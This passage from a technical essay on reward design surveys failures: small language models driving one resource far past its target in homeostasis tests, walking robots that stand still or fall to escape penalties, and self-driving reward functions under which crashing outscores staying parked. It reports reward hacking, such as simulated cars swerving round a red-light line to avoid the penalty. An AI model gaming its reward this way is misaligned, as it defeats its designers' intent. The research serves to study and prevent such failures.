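Marklund and colleagues conclude instead that the agent's capabilities should be limited. They show that the right limit can produce valuable results as well as avoid catastrophe. Only the first of these proposals relies on the shape of the reward, and I find it hard to see how a cap alone could answer the objection.

### Agents that have to keep a quantity within limits

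The objection concerns agents that are extremely good at optimising. Tests of real agents on bounded tasks have mostly shown a more basic failure, in which the agent does not stay within the limits.

Pihlakas built a set of gridworlds in which an agent looks for food in a 5-by-5 area. In one, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points when its food level is too low or too high, and in a third it has to regulate both food and drink. The agent can observe its internal levels, so it cannot fail for lack of a running total. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three network designs, for about a million steps, repeated the training 100 times, and tested the trained agents on 400-step episodes with new layouts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, got one practice episode and one test. Pihlakas also ran a simple program with hand-written rules to show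 what score was possible.

| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

On the first task, the best agents matched the hand-written rules. On the second, eight of the nine trained designs did worse than random moves, and on the third all nine did. When Pihlakas used the same layout for training and testing, the best score on the second task rose to −72.91, which is still very poor. The averages do not show whether the agents starved or overate. They may also hide rare but severe failures, since Pihlakas saw cases where agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

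Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only for numbers. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and both this amount and a random change between −5 and +3 affected its internal level. The model earned 1 point per unit consumed. If its level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance, so it lost 110 points for being 11 units too high. The model saw every earlier step and its rewards, with each kind of reward listed separately. Each model played 10 runs of 100 steps.

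Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to regulate, but with two independent levels they repeatedly drove one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. On that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target.

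In another task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks, with a logarithmic reward for each, so returns diminished, and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first stock from step 11 onwards, and the stocks ended at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 in the other stock, before counting the penalty. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one stock from step 6 in one run with this hint.

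This was not reward hacking, because the desired behaviour also earned the most points. It also differs from the behaviour of a runaway optimiser, to which Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare it, because an optimiser would not give up 109,840 points to gain 325. They also suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent answers, which seems to fit better with consumption that climbs in steps of 5. Training with plain weighted sums, they suggest, may have taught the models to favour a single aim. They propose training with diminishing returns or bands instead, but did not test this.

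Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, also report that once a model started to run away, it usually did not recover. They did not average the runs because the failures began at different steps and affected different resources, and an average would have blurred them. The tests therefore give no failure rate, and both models are small ones from 2024, so the runs show how such a failure can unfold but not how common it is in current models.

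## Walking robots that stand still, stall or fall to avoid penalties

The language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested ran up huge penalties for tiny gains. Walking robots tend to have the opposite problem. Training can make a policy so good at avoiding penalties that the robot stops walking.

Engineers usually train such a robot in a simulator and then copy the policy to the real machine. The basic task is to follow a commanded velocity, for example from a joystick. Rewarding speed alone may produce a gait that wears out the motors or shakes the robot apart, so designers add many penalties. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) describes a reward function with 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid.

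Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out a typical formula for Solo12, a small four-legged robot. It has one positive term:

velocity reward = c · exp(−‖commanded velocity − actual velocity‖²)

Here c is a weight, and the velocity combines forward, sideways and turning motion. The exponential equals 1 when the robot follows the command exactly and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The reward function subtracts penalties from this term for slipping, swinging a foot too low, tilting or bouncing, moving the joints far from their resting pose, losing power in the motors, and suddenly changing the joint targets.

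### Standing still

A robot that stands motionless in its resting pose incurs almost none of those penalties and still gets part of the velocity reward. If the command is 1 metre per second, the error is 1 and the robot gets e⁻¹, or 37%, of the maximum. At a command of 0.5 metres per second, it gets 78%. Aractingi and colleagues saw agents neglect the velocity reward and learn to stand still.

This can happen even when walking is the better policy. Suppose c is 1 and the command is 1 metre per second. A skilled walker follows the command exactly and incurs 0.3 in penalties, so it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per step. A beginner reaches half the speed and incurs 0.6 in penalties, so it scores 0.78 − 0.6 = 0.18. A robot that stands still scores 0.37. Because training changes the policy gradually, a standing robot has to walk clumsily before it can walk well, and clumsy walking scores lower than either.

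Aractingi and colleagues therefore multiplied all the penalties by a factor that starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1, a method from earlier work by Hwangbo and colleagues. At the start the beginner earns 0.78 and the standing robot 0.37, so the agent learns to move in any way it can and refines its gait as the penalties grow. The researchers compared this schedule with full penalties from the outset and ran each version three times. Agents with full penalties throughout kept the penalties low but followed the command poorly, and their results varied more between runs. Agents trained on the velocity reward alone followed the command very well but did badly on everything the penalties cover.

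The schedule changes what the agent learns along the way, but not the final formula or the policy that scores highest under it. If skilled walking incurred 0.7 in penalties instead of 0.3, standing would score higher at the end of any schedule. Aractingi and colleagues' tests of the power penalty show that the final weights still matter. They trained policies with different weights on that penalty and ran each in simulation at a forward command of 1.5 metres per second.

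| Weight on power loss | Average power (watts) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

They considered weights of 3 to 4 attractive because the robot used over 30% less power with a modest loss of accuracy. They report that training failed to produce good policies at weights above 10.

A schedule also has to run at the right speed, and newer work bases that speed on the agent's progress. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to put its feet on chosen spots. The robot moves up a difficulty level if it completes at least 10 stages of footsteps in an episode, and down a level if it completes fewer than 5. The penalty for misplaced feet starts at 0 and grows with the level, so it shrinks again if the robot starts to fail.

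### Waiting until the last second

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, removed the commanded velocity. Their four-legged robot had 6 seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away, and it earned the task reward only during the last second, according to how close it was. The policy could use any route or movement to get there, but it was penalised throughout for torque, collisions, jerky actions and hard footfalls.

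The robot learned to wait, then run toward the target at the last moment. Rudin and colleagues traced this to the discount factor, which makes later penalties count for less. Penalties are larger while the robot moves, and the reward comes at the end whether it moves early or late.

Suppose an episode has 300 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and standing has no penalty. Walking to the target takes 100 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and running takes 50 steps with a penalty of 0.25 per step.

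| Plan | Plain sum of penalties | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 10 | 6.34 |
| Wait 200 steps, then walk | 10 | 0.85 |
| Wait 250 steps, then run | 12.5 | 0.80 |

The run strains the motors most but has the smallest discounted penalty. Rudin and colleagues point out that real energy use is not discounted, so the formula understates the energy use the designer cares about.

The training algorithm needs a discount factor below 1 for stability, so they could not set it to 1. Instead they added a penalty for every step on which the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than 0.5 metres from the target. In the example, with a penalty of b per step, waiting forever loses b/0.01 in discounted terms. Setting off at once loses 6.34, so any b above about 0.063 makes every delay worse than setting off at once. The robot can still rest without penalty once it has arrived.

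A robot that shuffles along at 0.11 metres per second never incurs the penalty for slowness. Such a penalty also gives the robot no reason to attempt the hard part of a task. *APEX* (2026), on humanoids that climb onto high platforms, compared its own reward for progress with one that rewards any movement towards the goal and penalises low speed. According to the paper, a robot can collect the second reward without committing to the full climb.

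Rudin and colleagues' robot, which was rewarded only at the end, crossed gaps of 1.2 metres at a 95% success rate, against 0.15 metres for a robot trained to follow a velocity. A velocity reward drops when a robot slows down before or after a jump. But the late reward was harder to learn from, because the critic had to predict a single distant reward that the robot would lose if it crashed. Changing the random seed could make a whole training run fail. Rudin and colleagues also had to give the reward over a full second, because with a shorter window the robot learned to leap or lean at the target just before time ran out.

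### Falling to stop the losses

Training programs normally end the episode when a robot falls. If the penalties outweigh the velocity reward on most time steps, staying upright keeps lowering the robot's total reward, and falling prevents further losses.

Suppose an upright robot averages −0.3 per step over 1,000 steps, for a return of −300. A robot that throws itself down on the first step gets −0.8 for that step and nothing afterwards. Its return of −0.8 is far higher, although its reward per step is lower.

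The zero point of the reward scale is therefore part of the design. Add a constant b to the reward at every step of an episode that lasts T steps:

new return = (r₁ + b) + (r₂ + b) + … + (r_T + b) = old return + b·T

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's return by the same amount if all episodes have the same length, so the policies' ranking cannot change. If a fall can end an episode early, longer episodes gain more from a positive constant and lose more from a negative one.

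| Constant added per step | Upright for 1,000 steps | Falling on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | −100 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | −0.3 |

Discounting reduces the effect but does not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant adds about 100·b over a long episode, and the upright robot's losses come to about −30, still far below −0.8. Self-driving rewards made up only of penalties create the same incentive to end the drive.

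*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found the problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's examples. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the reward is calculated from D. One common formula, log D, is never positive, so it favours short episodes, while another, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it favours long ones. With both formulas, everything after the end of an episode is worth zero, usually by default.

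In their example, the expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. With the second formula and a discount factor of 0.99, the first move earns about 0.30 and the move into the goal 0.48, for a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes to the midpoint, returns to the start and then repeats the expert's route earns about 1.06, even though the step back earns nothing. The agent gains by looping, as the bicycle did, but here the reward is learned. *DERAIL* (2020) turned the idea into two diagnostic tests. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into a third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well on the −1 test and badly on the +1 test.

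Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this remedy does not account for episodes that can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

### Making it pay to stay upright

A designer who writes the reward by hand could instead penalize the fall. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 299 points, or about 29 with discounting, and the designer would have to adjust it whenever the other penalties changed. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) uses penalties of this kind. Its robot earns 400 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for getting stuck, 40 for running out of time, 10 for touching an obstacle with its body, and a constant amount per step. The first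 four events end the episode, so a robot that has no chance of reaching the goal loses least by touching an obstacle. Ignoring the rewards and penalties along the way, a robot that will either succeed or run out of time does better to continue than to crash if its chance of success is above about 7%, because 400 × 0.07 − 40 × 0.93 is roughly −10. The large success reward therefore keeps the incentive to crash small, except perhaps early in training.

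Another approach is to keep the reward positive on ordinary steps, so that a robot loses future reward by falling. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements. Each imitation term was an exponential like Solo12's velocity reward, so it could not be negative. When the head or torso touched the ground, the episode ended and the character received no reward for the remaining time. Ending episodes early also improved the training data, which would otherwise have consisted largely of characters struggling on the floor.

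Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot bicycle to jump onto tables and do front flips. Breaking a safety rule, such as a limit on joint position or motor power, ends the episode immediately. They note that this discourages violations because the average reward per step is positive. If the average were −0.3, the same rules would encourage violations, because ending the episode would spare the robot further negative reward. They enforced some rules only after a set amount of training and changed some reward weights on a schedule. The physical robot completed 94% of its single-table jumps.

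Many robot papers add a constant bonus for staying upright (b in the previous table). *Echo in the Steps* (2026), on humanoid parkour, weights it at 3, and Atanassov and colleagues weighted it at 10. A standing robot receives the same bonus as a walking one. Atanassov and colleagues' robot could collect another 10 for holding its body at the right height, so it could get a good deal of reward without taking a step. They ended any episode in which the robot made no progress through its footsteps for 8 seconds, which limited how long it could collect reward by standing still.

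A bonus for staying upright can make a robot less likely to attempt an obstacle. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a humanoid learning to cross stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of them to avoid falling. Under their reward terms, a robot that stands upright when commanded to walk straight ahead earns 2 per step for not turning and 1.1 for its posture, a total of 3.1. Following the speed command adds 2, for 5.1. If the robot falls at the obstacle with probability p and otherwise walks on for a long time, trying to cross earns an average of about 5.1 × (1 − p) per step. That beats standing only if p is below 39%, ignoring penalties and the part of the speed reward that a motionless robot keeps. Early in training, the robot falls more often than that. Adding 3 points for staying upright would lower the threshold to 25%, because the robot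 would lose more reward by falling.

Chen and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus of 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The bonus raises the threshold to 53%, and the wide band lets the robot slow down to climb. They also gave the robot time to recover its balance. Once it tips more than 63° from upright, the episode ends with a probability of 1% per step, so it has about 100 steps on average to recover.

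### A floor at zero

The crudest remedy is to set a step's total reward to zero whenever it is negative. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, does this for its walking robots, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a toolkit for training legged robots, turns on an "only positive rewards" option by default. Continuing to walk then can never lower the robot's return, so falling on purpose cannot raise it.

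The cost is lost information. Suppose the velocity reward is 0.8 on each of three steps:

| Step | Penalties | Total | Total with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slightly bad | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Very bad | 5.0 | −4.2 | 0 |

When both fall below the reward floor, an agent that thrashes about gets the same reward as one that is nearly walking properly, so it has no immediate reason to thrash less. If almost every early step falls below the floor, the agent has very little to learn from.

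The floor can also favour a rougher gait. Suppose the velocity reward is 1 on each of two steps. A smooth gait with a penalty of 0.6 on both steps scores 0.8 in total. A jerky gait with no penalty on the first step and a penalty of 10 on the second scores −8 without the floor, but 1 with it, more than the smooth gait. Once a step's total has reached zero, jerkier movement on that step doesn't lower the score. In *MuJoCo Playground* the penalty for ending an episode is one of the terms in the sum, so the floor limits that too, and a fall can lose the robot no more than that step's other rewards plus the rewards it would have collected later. The floor doesn't solve the Solo12 problem either, since standing still scores 0.37 and the beginner scores 0.18, both above zero.

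A milder option is to cap a single penalty instead of the whole sum. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tested this on a robot arm and a balancing two-link pendulum. It capped only the penalty for speed errors, so that rare, very fast movements no longer dominated the critic's training. The critic's errors shrank, though they were measured with only one random seed, and the cap restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward had failed. In the table above, a cap of 2 on the penalties would give the slightly bad step −0.1 and the very bad one −1.2, so their rewards would still differ. Both totals would still be negative, however, and a robot that produced many such steps would again get a higher total reward by falling.

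## Self-driving cars and the price of a collision

Walking robots stop walking when the penalties outweigh the reward for walking. Most published reward functions for self-driving cars have had the opposite fault, with a collision penalty so small that a car gets more reward from driving and crashing than from staying parked.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited 19 papers on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. The 19 included every such paper they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They studied 10 of these in full, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Only one of the ten gave its complete reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the missing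 details for the other nine by writing to the researchers.

### Crashing or staying parked

In their simplest test, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the second outcome. They added up the rewards for each drive without discounting, which was possible for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. A less rigorous check of the nine papers outside the focus group suggested that a similar share would fail.

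It is easy to set a collision penalty too low. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1,000-metre route and loses 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, while a parked car scores 0. The penalty must exceed 500 points for that crash to score lower than staying parked.

### Indifference points

The two reward functions that passed this test could still tolerate a great many crashes. To measure how many, Knox and colleagues treated driving as a gamble and staying parked as the safe choice, and looked for the success rate at which the two are worth the same:

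G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

G is the return of each drive, and p is the share of trips that reach the destination instead of ending in a crash. The indifference point is the value of p that balances the equation. Any driver with a higher p scores better than a parked car.

With a collision penalty of C, the example becomes 0 = 1,000p + (1 − p)(500 − C), which gives p = (C − 500)/(C + 500). A designer who will accept at most one crash in 1,000 trips needs p = 0.999, so C has to be 999,500.

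| Collision penalty | Return for a crash halfway | Share of trips that must succeed | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | None | – |
| 1,000 | −500 | 33.3% | 1 km |
| 10,000 | −9,500 | 90.5% | 10 km |
| 999,500 | −999,000 | 99.9% | 999.5 km |

The last column uses Knox and colleagues' conversion, (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length. A driver at the indifference point completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route. In this example the distance in metres equals the penalty, because driving and staying parked score the same when the points earned between crashes equal the penalty for one crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) put the average for US drivers at about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The penalty would have to be about 829 million points for a car that crashes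 more often than that to score below a parked one.

Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the nine reward functions allow with those of human drivers. They took the crash rate per kilometre of US 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from driving at or above the usual legal alcohol limit. None of the nine functions required safer driving than this estimate for drunk teenagers. The strictest would still score a moving car above a parked one if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The human figures are rough, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so road standards shouldn't apply to it.

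An indifference point describes the trade-offs a reward function favours, which can differ from how the trained car drives. Under any positive penalty, a car that can reach its destination without crashing earns more by doing so. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. Suppose squeezing through a gap would gain the car 50 metres before time runs out. With a penalty of 1,000, the car earns more on average by doing so if the crash risk is below 5%, ignoring the distance a crash would forfeit. With a penalty of 999,500, the risk must be below 0.005%.

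### Why designers keep the penalty small

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties mild. An agent early in training crashes often, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may correctly learn that it is not good enough to drive and settle on staying still, as the Solo12 robot did.

With a penalty of 999,500, a learner that crashes on half its trips averages −499,000 points, and one that crashes on 1 trip in 100 still averages −9,000. Both would score higher by staying parked. Driving becomes the better choice only after the agent is very good at it, and the agent needs to drive to become that good.

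A reward function made up only of penalties is the extreme case. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore et al., 2025) includes two agents with such rewards among its baselines, each with a fixed penalty for a collision and no other reward. Under this formula, a parked car and a perfect drive both earn 0, the highest possible return. The agent therefore has no incentive to drive, and driving clumsily risks a penalty.

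Knox and colleagues accept that an agent can get stuck, but they argue against making the crash penalty lenient to prevent this. The reward function defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding shaping rewards by a method with a guarantee. They also suggest fixing the true collision weight at a level acceptable on real roads and raising the training weight towards it, much as Aractingi and colleagues phased in their penalties. In the example, a learner that crashes on half its trips still gains by driving if the penalty is below 1,500, and one that crashes on 1 trip in 100 gains if it is below 99,500, so the penalty could rise through those values as the driving improves. Knox and colleagues did not test these remedies but listed doing so as future work.

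### The other sanity checks

The two comparisons belong to a set of eight checks. The other six are:

- Look for unsafe reward shaping. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded a driving habit, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of an outcome. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.
- Look for loopholes. If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, calculate the return of that drive and of the same drive without the bad behaviour. If the bad drive earns more, the formula is at fault.
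- Look for missing outcomes. A formula that rewards progress but ignores the passengers' comfort allows harsh acceleration.
- Look for outcomes that the formula counts twice. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the same dent.
- Be wary of tuning by trial and error, which all eight teams that described their design process had used. It may fit the reward function to one algorithm and one length of training.
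- Write out the whole problem, including the discount factor and the conditions for ending an episode.

Knox and colleagues consider a reward function faulty if it fails on loopholes, shaping or either of the two comparisons. They treat the last four items as warnings.

Knox and colleagues also found that rewarding progress is harder than it looks. At 1 point per metre on 1-kilometre trips, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 500 points, and so does a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They suggest expressing every outcome in money as one way to make such trade-offs explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if each kilometre of travel were worth $1, one expected death would cancel out the value of 11.6 million kilometres.

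### Drawing the weights at random

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained one policy on a wide range of collision penalties instead of choosing a single penalty. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a map. A single neural network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks, and learns from all their experience. This method, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself, is called self-play. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human driving.

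Each simulated driver's reward is the sum of the terms below. At the start of each episode, the program draws most of the weights at random from the ranges shown. The last column gives the values the team set for a long test of safe driving.

| Term | Effect on reward | Weight in training | Weight in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint or destination | +1 on arrival | Fixed | Fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
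| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −weight per limit exceeded, each step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Driving along the lane | Small gain, or a loss for driving against traffic | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Distance from preferred lane position | Small loss per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375 |
| Reversing | −weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
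| Moving faster than 2.5 m/s along the lane | +weight per second | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time, except when stationary | −weight per second | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

The program also varies the preferred position in the lane and how close a driver must come to a waypoint. The network receives each driver's reward weights as part of its input, so it learns to drive with any combination in the ranges. A user can then choose a driving style by setting the weights, without further training.

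Drawing the weights at random would achieve little if the network were not given them as input. Suppose a driver can dash through a gap in traffic, which gains 0.2 points but causes a collision 10% of the time. Ignoring the speed part of the penalty, a driver with collision weight w gains 0.2 − 0.1w on average, so dashing raises its return if w is below 2. The weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, so drivers that are given their weights dash in two thirds of episodes and wait in the rest. A driver that is not given its weight does best by acting on the average, 1.5, so it dashes every time. Because the expected return is linear in the weights, hidden random weights have the same effect as fixed average ones.

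Drivers do not see one another's weights or destinations. Each has to cope with neighbours that may be careful, ignore red lights or, rarely, drive against the traffic. The program makes the traffic even less predictable by occasionally blinding up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and making up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. It leaves those drivers' experience out of the training data, so the network does not learn to imitate them.

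Penalties still interact with the discount factor, which is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. Suppose a driver's future goals are now worth 3.5 points. Waiting 10 seconds at a red light lowers their value by 3%, or about 0.11 points, so a driver with a red-light weight of 1 should wait. Waiting two minutes lowers it by 33%, or 1.15 points, and running the light becomes the better choice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, and report that the policy also waits at much longer red lights in tests.

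For the long safety test, the team put 50 drivers in each simulated world, all with the settings in the last column. The cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (a collision or a car leaving the road). This can't be fairly compared with the human figure of 829,000 km, because every other driver in the test was an equally careful copy and the team had removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. In tests where other programs controlled the traffic, the same network beat specialised systems on three standard benchmarks.

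Gigaflow's collision penalty would not satisfy Knox and colleagues. With the safe settings, a trip with three waypoints and a destination earns 4 points. A crash halfway at 10 metres per second earns 2 − 4 = −2, less than the 0 for staying parked. But the indifference point, counting only goals and collisions, is a success rate of 1/3, so a car that crashed on slightly fewer than two trips in three would still score better on average than a parked one. The trained policy crashed far less than that, probably because a careful driver in this simulator can avoid crashes and still reach nearly all its goals.

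Another of the team's analyses supports this. They drew 200 random sets of weights, had the policy drive through recorded traffic scenes with each, and measured which settings best explained the differences between the routes. The preferred lane position explained the most, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal and the weight on lane centring. The collision weight was not among the top six. A driver with a high lane-centring weight would stay in its lane even when changing lanes would be faster, and one with a low weight on lane direction would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

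### What emerges from self-play, and what breaks

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried the recipe on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a real car. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 simulated years of experience, compared with 9,500. On one set of benchmark routes, their better-scoring network got 30 out of 100 and Gigaflow's got 93. The gap reflects differences in scale and maps as well as in rewards, but the team watched recordings of many failures and could often trace them to the reward formula.

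The policy learned some road rules without being rewarded for them. The team placed a car in the wrong lane before a turn in 128 staged scenes, and in all but one it moved to the correct lane before turning. No cars collided in 63 scenes where two cars would have crashed if both had kept their speed. However, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road in 59% of these scenes, even though the side road had a yield line. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome of only one scene, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first.

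The same was true of pedestrians. The reward function has no term for how a car should treat them. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the car stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front of the pedestrian in 15%. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39% of scenes.

The policy showed reward hacking at red lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a coloured line in front of the junction, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the junction without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark, unlike the simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not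 fully inside the junction when the light changes. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car uses.

Stop signs caused more trouble, because the team had deliberately left out a penalty for ignoring them. Tartu has many more yield signs than stop signs, and the two are not distinguished on its map. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created danger.

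The random weights produced varied drivers. Sisask and colleagues drew the collision weight from 0 to 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other driver's weight made little difference, perhaps because one careful driver can't always prevent a collision. Cars with a weight below 0.25 for leaving the road left it more often, and above that the rate was flat.

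As with the walking robots, ending a run early can act as a penalty in itself. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, hitting the edge of the road ends a driver's run if the driver's penalty weight for leaving the road is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, raising that weight from 0.49 to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.98 points to 1 point plus all future rewards. This jump had no visible effect, because the rate of leaving the road had already levelled off at weights well below 0.5. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, apply the rule to every driver. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stays where it is for the rest of the episode, so even a driver with a collision weight of zero has a reason to avoid collisions.

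### Simple and complex reward functions

Gigaflow's formula has ten terms. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared a simple reward function with a complex one, which helps show whether more terms produce a more dependable driver. Both had fixed weights. The simple one covered reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the complex one added terms for behaviour such as comfort and lane alignment. They trained a policy on each by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested it at intervals in busy traffic scenes.

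In traffic with self-play drivers, the policy trained on the simple reward caused almost no collisions. When a standard rule-based program controlled the other cars, keeping each in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, the policy's collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with more training. The policy trained on the complex reward showed the same pattern with a wider gap. Both policies had adapted to the habits of their training partners, and extra reward terms did not make those partners more varied.

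The simple reward did lower driving quality. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, a policy trained with this reward scored 67 out of 100 overall and 39 for comfort, while an older rule-based planner scored 92 and 95. The policy made progress towards its goal as often as the planner, but drove more roughly.

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with randomly drawn weights, in Gigaflow's manner, and picked three settings from it.

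- The aggressive setting reached its goal most often, but it also collided most and was the least comfortable.
- The normal setting had the fewest collisions.
- The cautious setting reached its goal least often and collided slightly more than the normal one, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

A heavier weight on caution therefore does not always make a car safer. Distelzweig and colleagues say that random weights produced robust drivers at Gigaflow's scale, but note that the method needs an enormous amount of training. The designer also chooses the ranges from which the program draws the weights, instead of the weights themselves.

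Their benchmark score instead multiplies a quality score by 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and by 1 otherwise, so no amount of smooth driving can make up for a crash. But a parked car also scores 0. The indifference point is therefore zero, and any chance of arriving, however small, gives a better expected score than staying parked. Staying parked could score better only if a collision had a negative score.

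Other teams have kept the random weights but changed other parts of the method. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use the random weights to train a teacher network that sees exact positions, then train a second network to imitate it from camera-like images. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate reward functions because they move differently and have different goals.

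Widening the range of weights does not account for anything the formula does not measure. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that do not work with human drivers, and that correcting them by adjusting rewards is brittle and laborious. They instead add a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play. Sisask and colleagues are considering the same step for Tartu because they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded at a line, so they cannot write a reward for yielding.

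## Experts tuning four numbers by trial and error

The driving teams that described how they chose their reward weights all trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the numbers and trained again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward function, and 22 of them (92%) had refined it by trial and error. Seven had changed the function because the agent had found a loophole, and 13 because its performance had levelled off too low.

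Booth and colleagues then studied the practice on a task so small that a computer can calculate the best policy.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid world

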